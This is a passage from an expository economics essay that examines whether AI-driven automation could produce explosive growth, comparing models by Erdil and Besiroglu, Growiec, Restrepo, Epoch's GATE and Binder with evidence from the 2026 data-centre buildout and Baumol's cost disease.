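Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that c leaves out robots and that they ignore how demand would affect the price of computing, and both omissions matter. They cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, c would be $115,000, and by their formula growth at a 20% saving rate would be about 7% rather than 30%. If half of them needed one, growth would be about 11%. Even with no robots to buy, growth would fall to 6% if the brain performed ten times as many operations as they assume, which is the higher-end estimate they consider.

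They expect costs to fall instead. Computing hardware had been halving in price about every two and a half years, and robots should become cheaper as factories make more of them. That may well be right, but the conclusion then depends at least as much on a forecast of hardware prices as on a forecast of AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether an economy could physically build so fast and point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, with AI's help. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because China could import equipment from more advanced economies and the world as a whole cannot.

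### Hardware and software as complements

The usual split between capital and labour is awkward for these questions because it puts chips and the programs that run on them on the same side. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide production differently:

Y = F(hardware, software)

Hardware is whatever performs physical action, including machines, buildings, chips and human muscle. Software is the instructions, whether they come from a person's thinking or from a program. To dig a trench, somebody or something has to decide where to dig and then move the earth. An excavator can replace a labourer with a shovel, and an AI system may be able to replace the excavator's driver, but digging a useful trench still takes both hardware and software.

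In this framework, people and machines are substitutes within hardware and, once AI can do every mental task, within software too. Hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, and production requires both.

To see what this implies, take σ = 0.5 with equal weights:

Y = 1 / (0.5/hardware + 0.5/software)

With one unit of each, output is 1. Now keep hardware fixed and let software improve or multiply. The table also includes the values that Growiec and colleagues use for the United States, σ = 0.83 and a weight of 0.44 on hardware:

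| Software (hardware fixed at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Hardware's share of income, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 99.9% | 15 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | 61 |

With σ = 0.5, unlimited software on fixed hardware only doubles output. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in software, and the owners of hardware end up with almost all the income. With σ = 0.83, output can rise to at most 61 times its starting level, and a thousandfold increase in software would raise it 15-fold with no new hardware. Whether fixed hardware is a serious limit therefore depends heavily on σ, even among values below 1.

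There is little evidence on the right value. Growiec and colleagues chose 0.83, along with the model's other settings, to roughly reproduce US output growth from 1968 to 2019, labour's share of income and the pay gap between mental and manual work; they did not estimate it directly. People supplied most of the software in those years, so the figure may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI supplies it.

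AI also needs hardware to run on. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. That is fewer than the 165 million workers in the US. Even if someone had written software equal to a human worker that year, the existing hardware could not have doubled the world's supply of workers, let alone made it unlimited.

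### The limit under full automation

People can copy a program at almost no cost, so Growiec and colleagues assume that AI runs on all the suitable hardware there is. The amount of software is then proportional to the amount of hardware. Write K for the stock of hardware and q for the quantity of software that each unit supports, which rises as AI improves. Once human work is negligible,

Y = F(K, qK) = K × F(1, q)

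The second step uses constant returns to scale, which means that dividing both inputs by K also divides output by K. The result is an AK model in which A is F(1, q). Better AI raises q and so raises A. But because hardware and software are complements, F(1, q) approaches a finite limit as q grows. In the example with σ = 0.5, it rises from 1 toward a limit of 2.

A Type I growth explosion needs A to keep rising. If A has a ceiling, better software raises the growth rate for a while, and then growth settles at a constant rate that depends on how quickly people can add hardware. Growiec and colleagues argue that A has a ceiling because physical work takes energy. Better instructions can reduce the energy wasted in moving a tonne of steel, but moving it will always take some energy.

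Growiec and colleagues count a machine that moves more steel, or a chip that does more calculations, as a larger quantity of hardware. The ceiling therefore applies to output per unit of physical capacity, not to output per dollar of equipment. If capacity keeps getting cheaper, K can grow faster than it does in the basic AK model, where the price of capital is constant. They therefore expect economic growth to approach the growth rate of compute, which they put at 20 to 30% a year based on past trends.

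The step from hardware to compute is the weakest in their argument. By their own measurements, hardware as a whole grew by 1.8% a year in the United States from 1968 to 2019, about half as fast as software. Only computing hardware grew at close to 20 or 30%. Their equation adds chips to other machines within K, so fast growth in chips can eventually raise the growth of the total. But if an automated economy needs chips together with trucks, buildings and furnaces, its growth will tend towards that of the slowest-growing essential hardware. Combining all hardware into one term therefore has the same problem as using a single K.

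Growiec and colleagues also state that they simplify their model by leaving out raw materials, energy and data. They treat these inputs as "given for free and in infinite supply", or at least as cheap enough never to run short, and leave a model without this assumption to later research. Their conclusion that hardware will become the bottleneck therefore refers only to machines, and assumes that the inputs machines need are abundant.

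### Scarce hardware and fast growth

The claims that hardware will be a bottleneck and that growth will accelerate can both be true. Return to the case of σ = 0.5 and suppose that existing hardware is worth three years of output. Unlimited software doubles output, so the same hardware is now worth only a year and a half of it, and A is 2/3. If people can buy more hardware at the old price, save 25% of output and lose 5% of hardware a year to depreciation, growth is

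0.25 × 2/3 − 0.05 = 11.7% a year

Hardware is the only scarce input in this economy and earns all the income. Every extra unit of output requires more hardware. Yet growth is several times the modern rate because people can use the extra output to build more hardware. If the quantity of hardware were fixed, the same software would double output once, and then growth would stop.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) contains the same two conclusions. Physical capital such as compute and robots replaces human thinking as the bottleneck, and growth probably accelerates because human thinking was the scarcer of the two. Owners of AI software might earn a rapidly rising share of income for a time, before the shortage of machines to run it shifts that income to hardware owners.

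Growth is sensitive to the price of hardware. If the rush to buy hardware permanently doubled its price, growth would fall from 11.7% to 3.3%, even with no change in the AI. Hardware is always a bottleneck in an AK economy, so debating whether it is one can miss the question that matters, which is how fast the stock of hardware can grow.

### When output follows compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a different way. He starts with a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers, given a finite but possibly very large amount of computation. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work this way.

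Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as energy production and logistics, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. For output to keep growing, bottleneck work has to expand or become infinitely valuable, while supplementary work does not. He proves that computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and moving some compute to it would raise output.

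From then on, compute sets the value of a worker. If a computer needs five units of compute to do what Ana does, having Ana do it frees five units for something else, so she is worth five units. When all work is bottleneck work, everyone's labour can be added to the supply of compute in this way:

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute that it would take to replace its workers. Constant returns to scale make output proportional to the total. (Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds a further term, which stays bounded.)

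Suppose Q and H are equal at first and Q grows by 25% a year. Output initially grows by 12.5%, because only half of it is growing. People contribute about 10% of the total after ten years and about 1% after twenty, while output growth approaches 25%. No technology has to improve except whatever makes compute more plentiful.

The result does not explain where the 25% comes from. Restrepo assumes that compute grows without bound and takes its path as given, so nobody in the model has to give up consumption to build it. He bases the assumption of unbounded growth on the historical record. The world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year, and has risen roughly another thousandfold since.

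The history of growth in computation is less reassuring for physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and says that Q can stand for a bundle of energy and computation where appropriate. But the thousandfold increases are in computation alone. If physical work needs energy and computation in roughly fixed proportions, the bundle can grow only as fast as energy does. The model also doesn't include robots as a separate cost.

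The assumption about compute also drives Restrepo's conclusion that automated science need not cause an explosion. When AI does research too, he finds that long-run growth is

growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. This is fast but constant, and an explosion would require the growth of compute itself to explode. If people bought compute with output at a constant price, however, that could happen. With β at 2, doubling compute eventually raises output 2.8 times, which pays for more than twice as much new compute as before, so the growth of compute would speed up. Restrepo's model rules this out by assumption, just as it rules out the possibility that compute becomes too expensive to keep expanding.

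Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, object on both counts. They call it a strong assumption that doubling labour and compute alone doubles output. Inputs that nobody can readily make with human work, such as rare earth minerals, might still limit growth. To recover Restrepo's results, AI would have to replace the use of materials, space and energy as well as people. Restrepo in effect already replies in his chapter that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, but he offers this as a reason for optimism and does not model it.

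They also object that taking compute as given hides much of what matters on the way to full automation. Past increases in compute came largely from better chips. Conventional processors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving quickly for longer. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, more computing would cost proportionally more money.

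At that point compute might stop growing. Firms buy compute to automate a task only if it is cheaper than employing people. If a computer could do a task but cost a hundred times as much as a worker, firms would not build a data centre for it. Thompson and colleagues warn that if such costs fall slowly, the economy could settle into a state where compute stays bounded. AGI in Restrepo's sense would then exist without the growth he derives from it. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model how compute is produced instead of assuming that it grows.

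### Four kinds of constraint

People who say that chips, power or minerals will constrain AI-driven growth can mean quite different things. A constraint may set the pace of growth, slow it, cap output or only delay the start. The next table applies each to the economy that grows by 11.7% a year, with output equal to 1 at the beginning:

| Constraint | Example | Output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
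|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the pace | Hardware is scarce, but people can multiply it at a constant price | 3.0 | 9.1 | 250 |
| Slows growth | Hardware costs twice as much | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Caps output | Production also needs an input in fixed supply | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Only delays | The stock of hardware cannot expand for five years | 1.7 | 5.2 | 140 |

In the capped economy, the fixed input initially receives 10% of income and is a complement to hardware, with σ = 0.5. Output eventually levels off at 7.3, but for more than 50 years it is higher than in the economy where hardware costs twice as much, and in the first decade it grows by almost 9% a year. For a forecast of the 2030s, a ceiling may therefore be among the least important of the four constraints. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about resource limits. They accept that such limits exist but question whether they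 would bind soon enough to prevent explosive growth.

The same physical obstacle can belong in different rows depending on the details. An input in fixed supply imposes a ceiling if σ between it and everything else is below 1. Trammell and Korinek note that at σ = 1 it only slows growth, provided technology keeps improving. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI also speeds up research, growth can accelerate even when doubling every input that can be accumulated raises output by only about 60%.

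Construction time is another example. A five-year wait for the first large robot factories would only delay growth. But if every new machine takes a year to arrive, each round of investment is delayed, and growth in the same economy falls from 11.7% to about 10% a year. A three-year wait lowers it to about 8%. The same wait lowers growth more in a faster-growing economy, because more growth is lost during the wait. At 30% a year, a one-year wait reduces growth to 23%, and a three-year wait to 17%.

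The effect of rising hardware prices depends on whether they level off or keep rising. A one-time doubling in the cost of hardware slows growth permanently, but output can still grow without limit. If the cost instead rose in proportion to the amount of hardware already in place, each year's investment would buy the same number of machines however rich the economy became. Depreciation would eventually offset these purchases, and the AK economy would stop growing, as Solow's does.

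## How cheaply and how quickly hardware can be built

In a fully automated economy, growth depends on how many machine workers people can buy with the economy's output. A machine worker means all the hardware that does one person's job, such as a robot, a share of a data centre or both. With the same AI, full automation gives growth of about 4% a year at one price per machine worker and about 38% at a tenth of that price.

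### The price of a machine worker

Let b be the number of machine workers that one human worker's yearly output can buy. The US economy produces roughly $200,000 a year per worker, so b = 1 means a machine worker costs $200,000 and b = 10 means it costs $20,000.

To find the growth rate, start before automation and choose units so that the workforce and yearly output both equal 1. Capital is worth three years of output, so it equals 3. At this stage it consists entirely of equipment, E, with an exponent of 1/3:

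Y = T × E^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

T is the level of technology. Output is 1 when E = 3 and L = 1, so T must be 1/3^(1/3), or 0.693.

Now let machines take over all the work. Owners divide the total capital K between equipment and machine workers. If they spend M on machine workers, they get b × M of them, so

Y = 0.693 × E^(1/3) × (bM)^(2/3), where E + M = K

As in the earlier robot example, output is highest with a third of K in equipment and two thirds in machine workers. Putting K/3 for E and 2K/3 for M gives

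Y = 0.693 × (1/3)^(1/3) × (2/3)^(2/3) × b^(2/3) × K = 0.367 × b^(2/3) × K

This is an AK model with A = 0.367 × b^(2/3). It describes the long run, when people make up a negligible part of the workforce. With saving at 25%, growth is 0.25 × A minus depreciation:

| b | Price of a machine worker | A | Growth, 5% depreciation | Growth, 31.5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400,000 | 0.23 | 0.8% | none |
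| 1 | $200,000 | 0.37 | 4.2% | none |
| 2 | $100,000 | 0.58 | 9.6% | none |
| 5 | $40,000 | 1.07 | 21.8% | none |
| 10 | $20,000 | 1.70 | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| 20 | $10,000 | 2.70 | 62.6% | 36.1% |

Growth reaches 30% when b is about 7.5, or a price of $27,000. If the price then doubled, growth would fall to 17%.

The last column shows what happens if all capital wears out or goes out of date as fast as computers do, at 31.5% a year. "None" means saving cannot replace the machines quickly enough, so growth from adding them eventually stops. In a less extreme case, only the machine workers depreciate like computers, and equipment lasts as long as before. With b at 10 and the same split of capital, depreciation then averages about 23% and growth is about 20%.

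Machine workers can also be very profitable without causing explosive growth. In this example, workers earn two thirds of output, so at today's wages a machine worker with b = 1 would pay for itself in 18 months, yet the economy would grow by only 4% a year.

These results assume that equipment and labour have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so that cheap workers can make up for scarce equipment indefinitely. If σ is 0.5, the same starting economy gives

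A = 1 / (1 + √(2/(3b)))²

Growth is then 2.6% at b = 1 and 10.8% at b = 10. Even if machine workers were free, growth could not rise above 20%, because each worker would still need equipment. So cheap AI and robots may not be enough if ordinary machinery and buildings stay expensive.

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson modelled how growth changes as robots get cheaper. In his model, which Trammell and Korinek describe, robots can do all human work from the start, but at first they cost more than people. The economy grows by 4.3% a year until robots become cheaper, and by 45% a year afterwards, even though the robots gain no new abilities at that point. However, Hanson assumes that the cost of effective capital halves every two years, roughly as it did for computing, which is a much stronger assumption for lathes and warehouses than for chips.

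### Robots that make robots

So far we have taken the price of a machine worker as given. In practice it depends on who makes the machines. If people have to make them, wages are part of the cost, and wages rise as labour becomes scarcer.

*Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) works out when robots can escape this dependence, using the earlier condition that robots must be able to produce more robots than they use up. In the paper's model, the economy uses robot services as it produces them, and the lasting parts of a robot count as machinery.

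Their main example has a robot industry in which machinery and work are complements, with σ = 0.5:

robots = 1 / (0.5/machinery + 0.5/work)

Even with unlimited machinery, one unit of work produces at most two robots. Let ν be the share of a human worker's job that one robot can do. Each robot then produces at most 2ν robots, so the condition holds only if ν is above one half. Ten robots can make at most eight new ones if ν is 0.4, and at most twelve if ν is 0.6. When σ is 1 or more, the condition always holds, because enough machinery can compensate for a low ν.

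If the condition is met only by a small margin, the return on machinery is low. In the example, the cost functions imply that the return in a fully automated economy is proportional to √(2ν) − 1, which is zero at ν = 0.5. At ν = 0.6 the return is less than a quarter of what it would be at ν = 1, because robots use up most of their output replacing themselves. For lasting growth, Ray and Mookherjee therefore also need some households to be patient enough to keep saving at whatever return the machines provide.

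In the same example, the limit on output can be low if only people can make robots. With unlimited machinery, 100 people could supply at most 200 robots, so automation would double the effective workforce and then stop. The price of robots would rise with wages, which would weaken the incentive to automate anything else. Ray and Mookherjee show that in this case, under fairly broad conditions, human workers' share of income never falls to zero.

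The part that still needs people could be installing the machines in a chip factory or maintaining a mine, rather than the final assembly of the robot. It would have the same effect if nothing could replace it. In July 2026, the Stanford lab's supply-chain measure showed no sign that electronics production was moving towards needing no human labour.

The number of robots has so far grown much more slowly than an explosion would require. According to *The industrial explosion*, an online essay that expects fast growth, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, a growth rate of about 12% a year. But people made those robots for a limited set of jobs, so this rate partly reflects weak demand rather than a limit on production.

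### How GATE models the expansion of compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the model whose default settings give 30% growth by 2035, does not assume that people can buy any amount of compute at a constant price. The price rises with the speed of expansion. Let x be the new compute people install in a year, as a fraction of what already exists. The cost per unit, relative to the ordinary price, is

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

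where a sets the strength of the effect and χ sets how sharply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. As an illustration, take a = 1 and χ = 3. Installing half as much compute as already exists then costs 58% more per unit than a very small purchase would. Installing as much as already exists costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and installing twice as much costs 4.3 times.

The formula represents an industry that has trouble expanding quickly. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build before production starts, and it needs specialized equipment from suppliers who also have to expand. In GATE, the extra cost depends on x, not on total compute. If the industry doubles, it can install twice as many chips the following year for the same premium. The extra cost therefore limits the pace of growth without stopping it.

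GATE limits compute in two other ways. About 30% of the stock depreciates each year, so x has to be 0.3 just to keep the stock constant. The amount of heat the Earth can get rid of also limits compute, but that limit is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, equivalent to several million billion Nvidia H100 chips.

GATE has no explicit limits on electricity supply, advanced chip-making capacity or other infrastructure, and Epoch AI acknowledges that including them could substantially change how much AI gets used and when. The model also leaves out data and regulation. Perhaps the most important omission for growth is any difference between tasks beyond how much computation they require. GATE does not treat laying bricks as a different kind of work from writing a contract, so automating physical work in the model does not require paying separately for robots.

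Some of GATE's simplifications make growth too fast, but leaving out technological progress outside AI tends to make it too slow. Still, a 30% growth forecast from GATE is not evidence that electricity and robots will be plentiful, because the model doesn't represent either separately.

### The case for rapid self-reproducing industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed attempt to include all that physical equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses government records of what each US industry buys from every other industry and what buildings and machines it owns. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if machines did all the work and owners reinvested all the output. He finds that physical output would double roughly every year, with no new technology beyond AI that can do human work.

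Part of the argument is that machine workers would be cheap. A humanoid robot contains much the same materials as a car, and Binder thinks it could cost about $30,000 in mass production. If it worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the longer analysis behind the essay, also estimates the cost of computing. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace over a hundred workers on a central estimate of the human brain's computing power.

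A robot that never rests does the work of more than four people on normal hours, so Binder's figures come to roughly $7,000 for the body and $3,000 for the computing per human job, or b = 20 in the earlier table. The computing figure is very uncertain because plausible estimates of the brain's computation span a factor of 10,000. If machine workers needed 100 times as much computation as the central estimate, computing alone would cost over $300,000 for each.

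Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not slow growth much. In the earlier table, the same rise lowers b from 20 to 2 and growth from 63% to 10%. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how easily labour can replace equipment. Binder's main calculation uses fixed recipes, in which a steel mill needs the same furnaces per tonne of steel however cheap its machine workers become. Furnaces, machine tools and buildings then make up most of the capital, so the cost of machine workers has little effect. The table instead assumes that owners always put two thirds of their capital into machine workers.

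With fixed recipes, though, ordinary equipment limits growth. Binder gets fast growth mainly because a self-reproducing economy would contain little of what makes up much of today's capital. It would mostly produce machinery, metals, energy and factories, and it would run the machinery and factories for longer hours.

The other reason is reinvestment. Binder's one-year doubling assumes that nobody consumes anything. He finds that if people reinvested half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Scaling from that figure, reinvesting a quarter would mean doubling every 40 months, or growth of about 23% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. He expects countries and companies to reinvest more than they do now to keep up with each other. That may be right, but it is a prediction about politics and competition and doesn't come from the industrial data.

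*The AI industrial explosion part 3* lets production methods change and finds still faster growth, with doubling times of four to eight months. One reason is that older US factories used more workers and less machinery per unit of output. If robots made labour nearly free, a steel mill built to a 1947 design might be a better investment than a modern one. The comparison is reasonable for steel or aluminium, which have changed little, but is weaker for goods that are now made very differently.

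### Construction delays

As the last section showed, construction delays reduce growth more when an economy is growing faster, so they matter a great deal in one that would otherwise double every year.

Binder explains this with a simple equation. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital per year, and the new capital starts working τ years later. The machines that start today come from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. If it grows at a continuous rate g, then

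g = a × e^(−gτ)

The solution gives these doubling times:

| Wait before new capital works | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Making capital twice as productive would halve the doubling time if capital could be built instantly, but shortens it by only 30% if construction takes two years. Better or cheaper machines would therefore help less and less unless construction got faster too.

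For the US economy, with factories running at emergency levels, Binder estimates that delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 13. He bases this on the fastest known projects, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days. Most factories take one to two years. Because builders spend the money gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time.

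These delays are shorter than the ones investors now face because the calculation in part 3 excludes order backlogs and all the time that permits and other regulation take. Without backlogs, a customer who waits several years for a turbine or a transformer counts as waiting only for the time it takes to make one. Excluding backlogs makes sense only once an economy has built enough turbine factories.

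Binder treats that period separately in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*. He points out that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to switch to maximum growth at once. He finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, and that total production would also take several years to double. Even his forecast therefore starts with a hardware shortage, during which investors would outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive.

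Readers who commented on the analysis disagreed about chips. One expected the main obstacle to be expanding the production of advanced chips, which is complicated and has long lead times. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so investors could build extra ones to make up for the delays. But he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his data. This is a weakness of the method, because the records show how much industries spend on chip-making equipment but not how quickly its few suppliers could produce more.

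### What the 2026 buildout shows

The construction of AI data centres provides a partial test. It shows how prices and delivery times respond when investors suddenly want much more of a particular kind of hardware. People still do most of the building, so it cannot show how fast robots could do it.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus using one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. He projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would take about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. Five technology companies' yearly investment is projected to reach $800 billion or more in 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020.

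A shortage of investors has therefore not been the main obstacle so far. But in 2026 the five companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so further expansion depends more on borrowing and outside investors.

By Binder's figures for computing needs and power use, one gigawatt could do the thinking of about ten million workers, at roughly $4,000 per worker. The planned 183 gigawatts could replace the thinking of nearly two billion people, more than ten times the US workforce. If those figures are roughly right, and AI becomes able to do the work, robots and other machinery will become scarce long before data centres do.

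Keeping this much hardware up to date would also be expensive. IT equipment accounts for about $28 billion of the $41 billion per gigawatt, or $5.1 trillion for all 183 gigawatts. At GATE's 30% annual depreciation rate and constant prices, replacing what wears out or becomes obsolete would cost $1.5 trillion a year, more than the average yearly cost of the whole buildout. Cheaper chips would lower the bill, but much of the investment would still go to replacing old capacity rather than adding more.

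Money has also turned into working data centres more slowly than developers planned. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports figures from Currence, an energy intelligence firm that tracks 777 large projects:

| Large data centres | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Announced since 2024 | 190 gigawatts |
| Due to open in 2026 | 16 gigawatts |
| Of those, under construction by July 2026 | 5 gigawatts |
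| Of those, with no visible construction | 11 gigawatts |

Currence expected 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late. Its own figures suggest this could be optimistic. Nearly 70% of the total had not been started by July, and large data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so those projects could hardly open by December. However, Currence may have missed some construction. The investment bank Jefferies found in June that builders had started on half of the US capacity due in 2026, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026).

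Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires an average of 23 gigawatts of new capacity a year from 2025 to 2032. Developers had scheduled less than that for 2026 and had started building even less. The projection might still come true, because most of the capacity could arrive in the later years, but construction would have to speed up considerably.

Currence names electricity as a main obstacle. Yet in Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown of an $8.2 billion campus, IT equipment costs $5.6 billion, the facility $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure only $0.4 billion, or 5% of the total. So an input can hold up a project even when it is a small part of the cost. This counts against Binder's reply about chip factories, at least for the early years, because he also relies on their small share of capital.

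### Higher prices and displaced investment

The AK model assumes a constant price for hardware, but this did not hold in 2026. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs have risen sharply as demand has outgrown production capacity. Together with higher software prices, these increases raised overall US inflation. Carollo and colleagues think hardware prices may keep rising "for a time".

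For comparison, if the price of all machine workers doubled from $20,000 to $40,000, growth in the earlier example would fall from 38% to 22%. A rise in memory prices alone would reduce growth by less, because memory is only part of the cost. The effect would also depend on how long the rise lasted.

The buildout has so far added little to US output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates its effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was about 2.5% of GDP, 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the related rise in share prices. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra investment was imported, and imports do not count towards US production.

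This estimate covers only the effect of spending on demand. It leaves out anything useful that AI does with the new hardware, so it is not evidence that data centres are a poor investment. It bears on the hardware assumption because the United States, like China before it, expanded quickly with the help of equipment bought from abroad. A forecast of 30% growth in world output can be right only if the Asian factories that make the chips expand too.

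The boom may also have replaced other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that lower housing investment has offset the upward pressure that data centres put on interest rates. Tariffs, interest rates and the end of earlier projects could explain some of these declines. But an economy moving towards self-reproducing industry would need more factories, and so far the growth has been in data centres instead.

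### Temporary and lasting shortages

The shortage of memory chips looks temporary. High prices make new factories profitable, and at the construction times that GATE uses, a factory started in late 2026 would begin production in the second half of 2028. Prices would be expected to stay high until then even if supply could eventually grow without limit. It would be more worrying if they stayed high after the new factories opened. Brown and Irwin (2026), in *SF Fed president*, report that Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, sees a risk that AI demand will spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up. In that case, one temporary shortage could follow another.

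Equipment for generating and delivering power is probably similar. Because it makes up so little of a campus's cost, developers can afford to pay much more for it, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand. Developers are also planning their own power supplies. According to Currence, projects with on-site or mixed generation make up nearly half of announced capacity but fewer than 10% of projects. If waiting times for turbines and grid connections began to fall while orders kept growing, that would be good evidence that the shortage was passing.

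Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. On 3 November 2026, US voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Robots that build faster would not remove these objections, and might add to them by allowing more construction.

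Binder expects such restrictions to move construction elsewhere rather than stop it, because places that allow it would become much richer. The November votes are consistent with this, since they were local. If developers respond by generating their own power and building elsewhere, the votes will cause delays and some extra cost. Restrictions would become a lasting constraint if whole states and countries adopted similar ones, particularly where power and land are most plentiful, or if each new site took longer to approve than the last.

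Total spending will be a poor guide to which of these is happening, since it rises both when people build more hardware and when the same hardware costs more. It would be better to compare spending with the gigawatts that start operating and the computation they provide. Suppose that by 2029 the new chip factories are open and yearly spending has doubled. If yearly additions to capacity have doubled too, the price rises of 2026 were a temporary effect of rapid expansion. If additions have barely changed, hardware is getting more expensive as people buy more of it, and the AK model's assumption of a constant price is wrong.

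## Tasks that machines do not do, or do not do much better

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, and economists now call an essential task a weak link if its low output limits total output.

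An economy with plenty of cheap hardware can still fall short of AK growth if some tasks are weak links. Machines may be unable to do a task, so that people are still needed for it. Or machines may do the task only slightly better than people and improve slowly, so that automating it gains little.

### Why spending moves to the tasks that improve slowly

Suppose that production requires thinking and physical work, and that the two are complements with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Thinking earns a third of income at first. Physical work, which here includes the machines and buildings it uses, earns two thirds:

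Y = 1 / ((1/3)/thinking + (2/3)/physical work)

Now let AI increase the output of thinking by 30% a year, while the output of physical work grows by 2%:

| Year | Thinking | Physical work | Total output | Thinking's share of spending | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 13% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 14 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.4% | 2.1% |

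Thinking improves just as fast in year 20 as at the start, but by then it hardly affects growth, because its price has fallen faster than its quantity has risen. With σ at 0.5, doubling the amount of thinking relative to physical work cuts its relative price to a quarter, so people spend half as much on it relative to physical work. Total growth is roughly an average of growth in the two kinds of work, weighted by spending, so it falls towards the slower one's 2%.

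The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and it became known as Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the standard example. Farms became so productive that food is now a small share of GDP, while the share of services that are hard to speed up has grown. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

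Computers may have followed the same path. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over those years, but its price fell even faster.

### The gain from perfecting some of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for how much an economy would gain if AI became unlimited at some tasks and left the others unchanged. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI perfects and Z the output of the rest. For any σ below 1, total output follows

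Y^(−k) = a × X^(−k) + b × Z^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b reflect the importance of each group. In competitive markets, the first group's share of income, s, is its term divided by the total, a × X^(−k) / Y^(−k).

As X grows without limit, X^(−k) shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. What remains is a fraction 1 − s of the original total. Since Y^(−k) has been multiplied by 1 − s, output itself is multiplied by

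(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For thinking as a whole, Jones and Tonetti assume that workers earn two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. Perfecting that third of the economy would raise output by 50%. The next table shows how the multiple depends on σ:

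| Share of GDP perfected | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
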